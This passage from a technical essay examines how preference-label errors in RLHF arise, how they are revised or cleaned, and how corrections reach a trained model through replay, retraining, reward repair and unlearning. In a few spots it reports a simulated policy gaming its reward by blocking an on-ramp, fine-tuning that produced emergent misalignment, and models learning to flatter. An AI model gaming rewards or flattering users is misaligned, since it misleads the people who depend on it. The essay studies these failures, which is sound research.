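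Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, call such legitimate differences human label variation, a term Plank introduced in 2022. They distinguish it from errors, which come from things like carelessness or misunderstood instructions. Better training and clearer instructions can reduce errors, but in their view developers should not try to eliminate the variation. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) warns that models trained on merged labels may simply reproduce the majority's perspective.

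This casts some doubt on the filtering in HelpSteer2-Preference, which may have removed many honest disagreements along with the mistakes. We can't work out how many of each it removed from the high kappa afterwards. The Skywork team also found contested cases hard. Its best method matched the human-verified labels on 93% of objective pairs but only 84% of subjective ones, and annotators discarded pairs when they couldn't decide which answer was better. The team says its strict procedure may not fully capture minority preferences.

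### A label can contain a choice between values

*Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 study, examined what happens when a dataset reduces several qualities to one verdict. In UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, GPT-4 scored answers separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. A popular version turns these scores into one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt.

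The researchers took 500 random pairs from that version and scored them again with three automatic scorers. Two general-purpose reward models matched the existing labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. The third scorer, trained to judge safety, matched only 45.2%. If chance agreement is 50%, those figures correspond to kappas of 0.46, 0.49 and −0.10.

The study concludes that the labels are consistent with one tradeoff between helpfulness and safety, rather than a universal standard of quality. If so, sending a disputed label to a reviewer would not settle the dispute. A reviewer who cared most about safety would often reverse labels that a reviewer focused on helpfulness would confirm, and neither would be wrong.

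But this is weaker evidence about people than it might appear. GPT-4 supplied the original scores and other models supplied the new ones, so the study doesn't show that human reviewers would split in the same way. An agreement rate of 45.2% is also close to a coin toss. It suggests that the safety scorer was judging something mostly unrelated to the original labels, rather than consistently preferring the opposite answer. On a harmless question about cooking, its preference may mean very little. (UltraFeedback also had an ordinary scoring bug, which nobody would defend as a difference of values.)

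Human safety labels raise a similar difficulty. Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant argue in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs* that there is no clear right answer to what a language model should do, and that annotators' social and personal backgrounds influence their labels.

### Letting the reviewer rule that both are valid

A defender of adjudication can accept much of this. The reviewer could first decide whether the disagreement involves a mistake and, if it doesn't, let both judgments stand. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) takes a similar starting point, without classifying variation in advance as entirely signal or entirely noise.

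The VariErr results suggest that this can work. Before review, the 500 items had an average of 1.76 different labels each. Removing labels that annotators had assigned and then rejected lowered the average to 1.50, and keeping only those that a majority of the other annotators accepted lowered it to 1.28. Review removed a good deal of disagreement without forcing a single answer on every item. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analysed the same judgments and found that the remaining disagreement followed stable differences between annotators rather than looking random.

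It's hard to tell a mistake from a matter of taste, though. When three members of Zhang's team independently classified the causes of 50 disagreements from each dataset, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.59 and 0.58. Reviewers of preference labels would probably often disagree about which they were looking at.

Sometimes the developer still needs a single label for training. Xu and colleagues suggest following the example of courts, where the majority's ruling is binding but judges who disagree can record their reasons. A developer could likewise train on the reviewer's choice and keep the rejected judgment and its explanation on record. If the company later changed its policy on refusals, it could start by looking for recorded dissents on that subject. A model trained before then would still learn only the reviewer's choice.

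### Training on every judgment

The alternative is to store every annotator's judgment and train on all of them. The loss is then smallest when the reward model's prediction matches the share of labels on each side. If three of four annotators prefer A to B, the model should give A a 75% chance of being preferred, which means scoring A higher than B by log 3, or about 1.1. Training on the majority label alone would keep increasing that gap.

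Zhang and colleagues trained standard reward models on every individual judgment and found that the models still couldn't distinguish contested pairs from pairs that people agreed on. One likely reason is that a single score can't separate mild agreement from a sharp split.

Their alternative predicts a distribution of scores for each answer, with a mean μ for its quality and a variance σ² for how much people differ about it. Suppose A leads B by 0.5 on average in two different pairs. In the first, the difference in scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, so only about 2% of people would strongly prefer A (a lead of at least 1.5) and practically nobody would strongly prefer B. In the second, the standard deviation is 2, so 31% would strongly prefer A and 16% would strongly prefer B. An ordinary reward model could give both pairs the same scores.

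The new models predicted which answer annotators preferred about as well as the standard ones did, and were somewhat better at spotting sharply contested pairs. Given one sharply contested pair and one other pair, the best model for each dataset identified the contested one 62% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for choosing which pairs to send to a reviewer, but far from reliable.

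Even with a perfect record of how annotators disagree, the developer must still decide what the chatbot should do. Standard RLHF doesn't preserve the proportions of annotators who prefer each answer. Under the formula given earlier for the best policy, a reward lead of log 3 multiplies the odds of A over B by 3^(1/β). If β is 1 and the starting model finds both answers equally likely, the policy gives A three times as often as B, which matches the annotators' three-to-one split. If β is 0.1, it gives A 59,049 times as often, so the minority's preferred answer almost never appears.

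Matching the proportions also wouldn't always be desirable. If a quarter of annotators think a request is dangerous, few developers would want the chatbot to refuse it at random a quarter of the time. Zhang and colleagues mention other policies, such as refusing if anyone thinks the model should, or asking the user to clarify an ambiguous question. Choosing among these is a decision about values, which the developer can't make from the distribution of labels alone.

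The distribution also depends on whom the developer asked. If 30% of users hold a minority view and four randomly chosen annotators judge each pair, the view will be missing from the labels on 24% of pairs. Xu and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators who reflect the target population, and acknowledge that preserving more perspectives costs more money and takes more computing time.

Storing everything also leaves open how to treat revisions. In the tax example, answer A has two-thirds of the support if all three judgments count, but the two answers are tied if only each annotator's latest judgment counts. Answer A has the wrong deadline in either case, so the developer still needs someone to check the date and decide that the disagreement wasn't about values.

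## Whether later judgments are more accurate than first ones

Last-wins, time-locking and adjudication all let a later judgment replace an earlier one. This improves the labels only if the later judgment is more likely to be right, which doesn't follow just from its being later.

### When an annotator and a reviser disagree

Suppose an annotator and a reviser independently judge the same 100 pairs, each of which has a right answer, and each person is right 75% of the time. On average, the reviser corrects about 19 of the annotator's mistakes and replaces about 19 correct labels with wrong ones. When the two disagree, the reviser is right only half the time, so overwriting the label does not improve accuracy on average.

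A reviser who is right 90% of the time corrects 22.5 labels and spoils 7.5, and so is right in 75% of disagreements. In general, if the annotator's accuracy is p and the reviser's is q,

odds that the reviser is right = [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

The reviser's odds of being right are 9 to 1 and the annotator's are 3 to 1. If there are only two possible labels and their errors are independent, the reviser's odds of being right when they disagree are 9 divided by 3, or 3 to 1. A reviser who is right only 60% of the time would be right in a third of disagreements, so always keeping the latest label would make the labels less accurate.

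When two equally accurate people disagree, each is right equally often, even if their judgments aren't independent, because a reviser who corrected more labels than they made wrong would be the more accurate of the two. Shared knowledge matters when the reviser knows more. Someone who knows everything the annotator knew, and also looks things up, might get the annotator's 75 correct pairs right and another 15. They would disagree with the annotator on only those 15 pairs and be right about all of them. Annotator 1 in the tax example was in roughly this position after checking the deadline, as were the shoppers who rated a chatbot again once they knew how their purchase had turned out.

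### The same person asked twice

When an annotator judges a pair again without having learned anything new, the second judgment is as accurate as the first, so a changed answer is right about half the time. If all the changed answers in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study were due to random slips, any single answer had a 3% to 11% chance of being a slip.

Some answers may not express a preference at all. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, draws on survey research going back to 1964. In that research, many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart, apparently because they had no opinion on it.

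The team looked for similar behaviour in PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which an annotator scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The team judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14.

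They selected these cases because the scores differed, so we can't use the 44 to estimate how often annotators contradict themselves. But the cases do show a limit of last-wins. There is little reason to treat any of the three scores for the greeting as the correct one, and last-wins would keep whichever came last.

Wording alone can also change a judgment. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a prompt is, three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version. In 16.7% of the 281 such comparisons, the two scores differed by more than 30 points.

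Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This is weaker evidence about revision than it sounds, because the filter didn't use repeated judgments. It measured how much an annotator's scores varied across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency = variance within the theme / average variance of random sets of that person's scores

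An annotator can get a high ratio for sensibly judging one self-harm prompt dangerous and another innocent. The verdict flips come from simulated votes by five randomly chosen annotators. The appendix counts 17 prompts that flipped when only the steadier half of annotators could vote and 11 that flipped when only the less steady half could, so the 18.6% may combine the two counts.

The more consistent half of raters scored prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average. Filtering out the other raters would therefore make the labels stricter, but not necessarily more accurate. The paper acknowledges that someone who misreads the instructions in the same way every time will look perfectly consistent, and it leaves open whether the filtering would improve a reward model.

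The paper advises showing annotators 5% to 8% of their old items again, with at least 20 others in between. In its example, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. The repeats help a developer choose a revision rule because they show how often labels change without any new information. If 10% of labels change when people simply see a pair again, and 12% change after the company issues a new guideline, the guideline probably explains few of the changes.

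### What reviewers found with a critic's help

A reviser can also know more because software points out something the annotator missed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to find errors in ChatGPT's answers. For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, explained each bug, and rated critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model on those ratings and used it to train CriticGPT.

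CriticGPT also critiqued a large subset of the ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated "flawless". Whenever it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of those reviews, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

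The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, so the critic wasn't necessarily four times as good as the second contractor at finding errors. If it flagged a quarter of the answers, the confirmed problems would amount to 6% of all the "flawless" answers, no more than the second contractor found unaided, though the critic would still have saved three-quarters of the reviewing. If it flagged half, the share would be 12%.

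The contractors who confirmed these problems had also just read an argument for lowering the rating, and CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. McAleese and colleagues found many more invented problems and nitpicks in critiques written by models than in those written by people. Critiques that contractors wrote with the model's help fell in between. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to identify a real bug, so a developer who wants to miss fewer errors has to accept more false alarms.

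These results are from 2024. A current model would find more errors, but a reviewer would still have to notice when a convincing critique is wrong. Contractors in the study also typically rated their own critiques more highly than independent raters did, which is a reason not to leave revision to the original annotator.

### Finding wrong labels without asking anyone again

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for errors in HH-RLHF using only reward models. They trained ten on the same labels in different random orders and calculated how far each pair's chosen answer was ahead on average:

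preference strength = average of r(chosen) − r(rejected)

For about a quarter of the pairs, the models scored the rejected answer higher even though they had trained on the opposite label. In one such pair, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen answer was "That's a tough one", and the rejected answer was a paragraph of sensible advice.

As a check, the team had GPT-4 judge a separate validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest preference strength, 54.4% of pairs with strength near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest. If GPT-4 was right, reversing the labels in the lowest group would make about 84% of them correct, while reversing those near zero would make them slightly less accurate.

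The team then reversed the 10% of training labels with the lowest strength, trained a chatbot, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of a chatbot trained on the original labels. On prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, the chatbot trained with the reversed labels won 66% of comparisons and lost 10%. On ordinary requests for help, it won 20% and lost 20%.

### Removing suspect labels usually works better than reversing them

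HH-RLHF may be an unusually favourable case for reversing labels. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 automatic cleaning methods on four preference datasets. They cleaned each dataset, trained Llama 3 8B on it with DPO, and scored the model's answers with a reward model that was not used in the cleaning.

The most reliable method was a vote among six public reward models, which treated a label as suspect if more than half of them preferred the rejected answer. These are the average scores after training:

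| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removal helped on all four datasets, while reversal helped only on HH-RLHF. Five of the methods were tested with both removal and reversal, giving 20 direct comparisons across the datasets. Removal scored higher than reversal in 16 of these. Removal improved on the score without cleaning in 13, and reversal did so in 3. The vote with removal also raised the score in 26 of 28 further tests with seven other training algorithms.

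Yeh and Li read 50 of the suspect pairs from HelpSteer2 to find out why. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no product data. The answers were generic or invented, and ranking either one first taught the model nothing useful. Some suspect labels were correct, so reversing them created new errors.

In the Skywork project, reversing labels clearly beat removing them only when human judgments guided the decision. Together, the results suggest that automatic methods are better at finding pairs not worth training on than at identifying which answer should have won. This favours a revision rule that keeps a suspect pair out of the next snapshot, with its label unchanged, until a person has reviewed it.

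### The model as its own reviser

Other methods don't choose between keeping and reversing a label. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, build the arithmetic of annotator and reviser into training, with the model itself as the reviser. If the annotator is right with probability η, and the model puts the probability that this label is right at p, then the confidence in the label is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

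If an annotator is right 75% of the time and the model gives a 75% probability that their label is wrong, then w, the estimated probability that the label is correct, is 0.5. If the model gives a 90% probability, w falls to 0.25, the same as for a reviser who is right in 75% of disagreements. Training weights the recorded label by w and the reversed label by 1 − w. The method also estimates each annotator's reliability as the average w across their labels.

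Adding this to DPO raised a Mistral model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison with reference answers, from 28.5% to 35.5%. With CPO, a related training method, the same model gained only 1.3 points.

The formula treats the model's confidence as its accuracy. Suppose the model is 90% sure that a label is wrong, but is right only 60% of the time when it is that sure. The label then has a 67% chance of being correct, but the method gives it a weight of 25%. Cao and colleagues warn that a badly misaligned starting model could be very confident in wrong labels, though they did not see this in their experiments.

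Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, add a third possibility, that neither answer is clearly better. Their method, posterior label correction, starts from the margin inside the DPO loss, which measures how strongly the policy has come to favour the chosen answer. It rescales this margin to z, the number of standard deviations above or below the recent average. Each pair then gets three weights, in proportion to

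- keep the label: a · exp(z / τ₁)
- reverse it: b · exp(−z / τ₁)
- treat the pair as a tie: c · exp(−|z| / τ₂)

where a, b and c are starting weights, and τ₁ and τ₂ set how sharply the weights respond to the margin. If all five settings are 1, a pair with an average margin gets a third of each. A pair one standard deviation below average gets 79% for reversing and about 11% for each of the others. Training begins with ordinary DPO and brings in the corrections gradually, because the margins mean little at first.

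The method corrects one training run without changing the stored labels. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the resulting models won 60.5% of comparisons with models trained by ordinary DPO on the same data. The next best method averaged 55.5%. The benefit depended on how bad the labels were. On two fairly clean datasets the method roughly tied with DPO, but it won about 70% of comparisons when the researchers reversed 30% of the labels in those datasets.

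Its estimates for individual labels were much less reliable. When the researchers reversed 20% of the labels as a test, the "reverse" weight averaged 0.47 on those labels and 0.20 on the rest. But there were four times as many unreversed labels, so they received about 62% of the total "reverse" weight. Some of them were probably already wrong. Still, Cho and colleagues say that the weights should not be treated as an audit of the dataset. The weights can improve training on average without being accurate enough to justify changing anyone's recorded judgment.

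### How corrections drift towards a model's view

Many of these methods use a model to flag labels that may be wrong. This saves a lot of work, but it can bias the labels even if a person reviews every proposed change and makes no mistakes.

Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain a confident answer and a cautious one, and each kind is better half the time. Annotators label 80% of the pairs correctly and err equally often in both directions, so 100 wrong labels favour the confident answer and 100 favour the cautious one. A model that always scores the confident answer higher flags the 500 labels that favour the cautious one. A perfect reviewer checks all 500 and reverses the 100 that are wrong.

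Accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but the labels now favour the confident answer in 600 pairs and the cautious one in 400. Although every correction was right, the dataset has acquired some of the model's bias because nobody checked the 100 wrong labels that matched the model's predictions. A reward model trained on this data could learn to favour confident answers, and the imbalance could grow if the developer used that model to choose the next labels for review.

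Reviewing 500 random pairs would have raised accuracy by the same amount, on average, and kept the labels balanced, partly because the model in this example is no better than random checking at finding errors. A good model finds errors much faster, so a developer would have good reason to use one. Adding random pairs to the queue, as suggested earlier for test sets, would also show which way the remaining errors are biased.

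Reviewers who defer to the model can increase its agreement with the labels without making the labels more accurate. Suppose the labels and the model are each right on 80% of 1,000 pairs, independently, so that they disagree on 320. If reviewers side with the model in 70% of these disagreements, regardless of which is right, they reverse 224 labels, half of them wrongly. The labels' accuracy stays at 80%, while the model's agreement with them rises from 68% to 90%.

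The published results make it hard to tell how much of this happens in practice. Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on human labels and on GPT-4's labels for the same validation pairs. Models trained without reversing any labels did better on the human labels, which the team attributes to overfitting to the annotators' mistakes. The answer about studying for a test supports that explanation. But the same pattern would appear if the reversals had moved the labels away from what people prefer and towards what language models prefer.

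The evidence for the more recent gains has the same weakness, because reward models or language models did most of the scoring. Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o's judgments with human ones on 50 examples and report high agreement. They also point out that, without a true answer for each pair, they can't measure how many correct labels a cleaning method wrongly flags.

Cho and colleagues checked whether their model was merely confirming its own early errors. When they extended the initial period of ordinary DPO from 7% of training to 30%, the method was about as good at identifying the labels they had reversed. But they had reversed those labels at random, and a model can learn to spot random errors from the correct labels around them. It cannot do this when the same mistake runs through the whole dataset, and the researchers acknowledge that the margin may mislead when the policy and its starting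 model share systematic errors.

### What a randomised study would need to show

A randomised study could separate the effect of judging later from the effects of knowing more and of choosing which labels to review. The researchers would draw pairs at random from an existing dataset, whether or not any model disagreed with the labels, and assign them at random to groups:

- the original annotator judges the pair again with no new information
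- a different annotator judges it with no new information
- a different annotator judges it after searching for relevant facts
- a different annotator judges it after reading a model's critique

Annotators would relabel the answers without seeing the original label, and the answers would appear in random order. Experts who didn't know which judgment came first would then decide which, if either, was right. They would need to examine only the labels that changed, because the others are as accurate as before.

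If recency alone justifies last-wins, more than half of the changes in the first two groups should be improvements. If the advantage comes from information, the share of improvements in those groups should stay near half, and the group that searched for facts should do clearly better. A critique is worth using if it produces more good changes than bad ones on a random sample that includes pairs where the critic's complaint is false. The experts should also record how many of the remaining errors match the critic's preferences, since accuracy could rise despite the kind of drift described above.

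The study wouldn't have to be very large. Each group needs about 200 changed labels to distinguish a 60% success rate from 50% with the usual statistical reliability. If 10% of labels change, each group needs 2,000 judged pairs, which would cost between $200 and $1,400 at the prices the Skywork team paid. If only 6% change, as when the second contractor rated "flawless" answers, each group needs about 3,300 pairs.

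More accurate labels might still not produce a better model. McAleese and colleagues assumed they would, because training separate models to find out was too expensive, but noted that a critic could introduce consistent new biases that make training worse. To test whether revised labels improve the model, the researchers would train one reward model on each group's revised labels and another on the original labels for the same pairs. They would then compare both with new human judgments, because a language model judge might favour labels that resemble its own.

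## What it takes to carry a corrected label into a trained model

Suppose reviewers find 2,000 wrong labels among the 100,000 that a chatbot learned from, and the developer corrects them all. Users will notice no difference, because the chatbot runs on its trained parameters, not the labels.

The developer can repeat the training, train the existing model a little further, or leave the model alone and work around the fault. These remedies differ greatly in cost and in how much of the damage they undo. For all of them, the developer needs good version records to know which models were trained on the faulty labels.

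### Why nobody can simply subtract a label

Training changes the parameters in a long series of small steps, and each step depends on the ones before it. Two labels are enough to show this dependence. Let d be the reward model's score for the better answer minus its score for the worse one, starting at 0. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, with a step size of 1 for simplicity, a correct label raises d by 1 − σ(d) and a reversed label lowers it by σ(d).

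If the first label is reversed, d falls to −0.5. A correct second label then raises it by 0.62, to 0.12. If both labels had been correct, d would have ended at 0.88.

Now suppose the developer kept a log and knows that the first label subtracted 0.5 when it should have added 0.5. Adding 1 to the final value to correct this gives 1.12, which is too high. The second step was larger than it should have been because it partly made up for the first. In a real run, a wrong label can alter every later step in this way, across billions of parameters.

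### Replaying the run from a checkpoint

In the most thorough remedy, the developer returns to a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) from before training used the first wrong label. The developer then corrects the labels and repeats everything that followed under the same conditions.

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) tested whether such a repeat can be exact. The experiments continued training open language models on ordinary text, and deleted examples instead of correcting them. For every small batch, the software logged which examples it contained and their order, the random seed, the learning rate and where each update ended. During the replay, a blank example with zero weight replaced each deleted one, so the other examples kept their positions.

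The result matched a separately run reference to the last bit, in all 2.8 billion parameters of the largest model. The optimiser's state, the running averages that help set the size of the next update, matched too. (The two runs shared most of their code, so the comparison would not reveal a bug in that code.)

For the largest model, the log took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint. But the developer must have kept the log from the beginning, along with a suitable checkpoint, and must use the same software and hardware. All these tests ran on a single GPU, whereas developers train large chatbots on many.

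What counts as the same run is also partly a choice. When the software removed the deleted examples and closed the gaps, training on the same remaining examples produced a different model. Correcting a preference label should avoid this problem, because the pair keeps its place and only the chosen and rejected answers swap.

An exact correction may still make little visible difference. In one test, Abdullah X removed 400 of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors from a Llama model's training data, and the model's scores on those questions barely changed. The training had been light and nobody had tested the model beforehand, so this result is weak evidence of how well deletion works in general.

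### Why replay rarely saves much time

Replay is cheap only if the wrong labels came late in the run. Suppose m wrong labels are scattered at random through a single pass over the data. Even with a checkpoint just before the first of them, the developer can expect to repeat about

m / (m + 1)

of the run. That is half the run for one wrong label and 95% for 20. For 2,000 wrong labels among 100,000, it is 99.95%, because the first one turns up on average at about position 50. In the largest test, which deleted a random 5% of the examples, the replay took 3,136 seconds and the original run 3,183. When the deletions made up 1% of the data and all came late, a smaller model had to repeat only 41% of its steps.

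Developers usually shuffle labels before training, so even if a software bug reversed only one afternoon's labels, they would be scattered across the whole run. Training on the same data twice increases how much must be repeated, because every label then appears somewhere in the first half. Correcting a single wrong label would mean repeating the run from the point where that label was first used, which is three-quarters of the run on average.

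With RLHF, replay can at best shorten the reward model's training. The reward model scores the policy's answers from the first step of policy training, so if the reward model changes, policy training has to start over.

A developer could instead plan for corrections by dividing the data into portions, training a separate model on each and combining their outputs. With this design, called SISA, correcting a label requires retraining only the model that used it. This works well for one correction, but if 2,000 errors fell at random across 20 portions, each portion would contain about 100, and the developer would have to retrain all 20 models.

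### Retraining on the corrected labels

A developer without the logs can retrain the reward model on the corrected labels, then repeat the policy optimisation. This removes the influence of the errors that reviewers found, but takes nearly as much compute as the original training. The new run will also differ from the old one in random ways, so behaviour unrelated to the corrected labels may change.

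Retraining doesn't fix errors that nobody found. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters for image classifiers. They added a small white mark to 1% of the training images and gave them all the same wrong label, so the classifier learned to assign any marked image to that class. They then removed some of the marked images and retrained from scratch.

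Retraining did not help until at least 80% of the marked images had been identified. In a set of 500 marked images, about 100 unidentified ones were enough for the fault to persist. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) likewise argues that retraining, the usual standard for judging other methods of removing data, stops being a good standard when some of the bad data is still unidentified.

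Goel and colleagues also swapped half the labels between two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. In this test, retraining helped steadily as they identified more of the swapped labels.

Habits that labellers share are more dangerous in preference data than scattered misclicks. If reviewers correct only half of the labels that favour flattery, the model may still learn to flatter from the other half, so a developer who finds a systematic fault should look for more examples of it before retraining the model.

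### Repairing a reward instead of replacing it

A developer who knows that a reward is faulty doesn't necessarily have to learn a new one from nothing. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the old reward and learn a correction to it:

new reward = old reward + g

They begin with a human-written reward that contains a loophole. In a traffic simulation, for example, the reward was the average speed of all vehicles. A policy controlling several self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramp, which kept motorway traffic fast by preventing other vehicles from joining it.

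To learn g, the method compares the current policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. Where the old reward already ranks two examples correctly, a penalty keeps g close to zero. Where it ranks them wrongly, the method favours lowering the reward for the worse behaviour over raising it for the better one. The researchers then train a new policy on the repaired reward, compare it with the reference policy, and repeat the process.

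The experiments covered four simulated tasks: traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and watering tomatoes in a small grid world. Each round used between 361 and 6,241 preferences. After two rounds, the method outperformed every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, on three tasks and matched the best alternative on traffic. It also worked when the reference policy behaved at random, apparently because that policy only has to supply a useful contrast.

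The repair did not always last. On the insulin task, performance eventually deteriorated when the researchers trained a policy on the repaired reward for much longer than they had during the repair. A developer who repairs a reward should therefore test it with at least as much training as the final policy will get.

These results don't transfer directly to a chatbot's reward model. The preferences came from the simulators' true rewards rather than from people, and the faulty rewards were hand-written formulas rather than models trained on bad labels. The saving is also only in the number of judgments. Every round still needs a new policy, and producing one may well be the most expensive part for a chatbot.

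### Fine-tuning on good examples

Instead of going back, the developer can train the finished model a little further on good examples. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests that surprisingly few may be enough. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. After being fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

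They then fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps, the rate of misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. The paper reports this as 120 examples, although 35 steps of four examples each would make 140. Either figure is only about 2% of the number of examples that caused the misalignment.

Good health advice worked nearly as well as secure code and left 0.5% of answers misaligned. But the model realigned with health advice ended up more likely to write insecure code than the one realigned with secure code. The researchers suggest that examples from a different field mainly suppress the spread of bad behaviour and do less than examples from the original field to reverse what the model learned.

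On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The researchers don't claim that light fine-tuning can fix misalignment in general.

The cause of a fault may remain even after the model passes the tests. The same team found a pattern of internal activity they call the "toxic persona", which is most active on text by morally questionable characters. When they mixed good and bad training data, this pattern became noticeably stronger at 5% bad data, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Visible misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. After fine-tuning away a fault, a developer could check for such patterns as well as read the model's answers.

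Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related patterns in four open models. By strengthening or weakening a single pattern, they could return misaligned models to near-normal behaviour, or cause an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. This suggests that models already have the capacity for misaligned behaviour before they are trained on bad data, and that fine-tuning mostly changes how readily it appears.

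It is unclear how far these results apply to preference labels. The bad data in these experiments were thousands of complete answers with the same kind of fault, so the correction had a clear target. With 2,000 unrelated labelling errors, there may be no single behaviour to train away.

### Finding and unlearning the labels behind a bad answer

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular training data without repeating the training run. Much of the research is about privacy, where people ask a company to delete their data. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies unlearning to preference labels.

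The method starts with a bad answer and searches for the labels that led to it. The reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers. For each training pair, the method takes the difference between the lists for the chosen and rejected answers. It then looks for a set of nearby pairs whose differences, in the right proportions, add up to the bad answer's list, or come as close as the training data allows.

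The researchers then train the reward model in the opposite direction on those labels. They can't do this to the policy directly, because a label compares two answers and the policy writes only one. So they use the altered reward model to fine-tune the policy on the prompts it had answered badly, with a penalty for changing its behaviour on the others. DPO should make this simpler, since Rafailov and colleagues' loss already expresses each label in terms of the policy.

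For the smallest model, which had answered 29% of 500 test prompts badly, the search identified 2.4% of the 44,800 labels. GPT-4 judged the RLHF model better than its starting model in 68.0% of comparisons before unlearning and 78.5% afterwards. For a larger model that wrote summaries, the figure rose from 68.4% to 72.5%.

Liu and colleagues also compared the models directly before and after unlearning. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the smallest model beat its earlier version 79.1% of the time on prompts it had answered badly and 70.8% of the time on all 500 prompts. They take the lower overall figure as a sign of minor harm to answers that had been good. But the two figures imply that the model won about 67% of comparisons even on the prompts it had already answered well. If there were no ties, about a third of those answers got worse and two thirds got better.

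The labels that the search finds may be correct. In the paper's example, someone with a job interview at a coffee shop asks what to wear, and the model suggests leggings or high-rise jeans. The search traced this partly to a label from a conversation about comfortable casual trousers, where leggings were a sensible suggestion. The model had applied that preference to a job interview, where it didn't fit. Reducing the label's influence improved the answer, but changing the label in the record would be wrong.

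### How far to push the model away from a label

While the reward model still prefers the wrong answer, training in the opposite direction also corrects it more weakly than ordinary training on the corrected label. If the model scores the wrongly chosen answer higher by d, each unlearning step reduces d with a weight of 1 − σ(d), while each step of ordinary training reduces it with the larger weight σ(d).

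| Lead of the wrongly chosen answer | Weight when unlearning the old label | Weight when training on the corrected label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Unlearning starts slowly and speeds up after the model's ranking of the two answers has reversed, so the developer has to decide when to stop. Training on the corrected label slows down by itself, and it is usually the better choice if the developer knows which answer should have won. Unlearning makes more sense when a label is clearly harmful but neither answer should have won.

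### Unlearning when most of the errors are still hidden

Unlearning is attractive mainly because a few known errors might be enough to remove the effect of many unknown ones. Goel and colleagues found that one method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, sometimes did this. It shrinks the parameters that matter much more for the bad data than for the rest. With only 10% of the marked images identified, the method removed the effect of the mark. Retraining could not do so even when far more of the marked images had been identified.

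However, the method lowered average accuracy on unaffected images by 8.9 percentage points on one dataset and 3.3 on another. It also failed completely when the fault was swapped labels. According to the researchers, the white mark depended on a small number of parameters, while the confusion between cats and dogs was spread across many, so shrinking enough of them to remove the confusion would have damaged everything else.

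A mistaken preference for confident answers seems more like the cats and dogs example, which is discouraging. A result from medical images with only two possible labels is more hopeful. A method that pushes the model away from the identified wrong labels removed the effect of the mark, even when researchers had found few of the marked images, because moving away from one label meant moving towards the other. Preference labels usually have two options as well, although sometimes neither answer should be preferred.

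Later work has tried to make unlearning less dependent on finding every error. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) introduces a method intended to work for different kinds of corrupted data, whether developers have found much or little of it. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) introduces a method that doesn't need the original training data. It measures how a model's parameters change when it is trained on other images with deliberately scrambled labels, then subtracts some of that change from the model being repaired.

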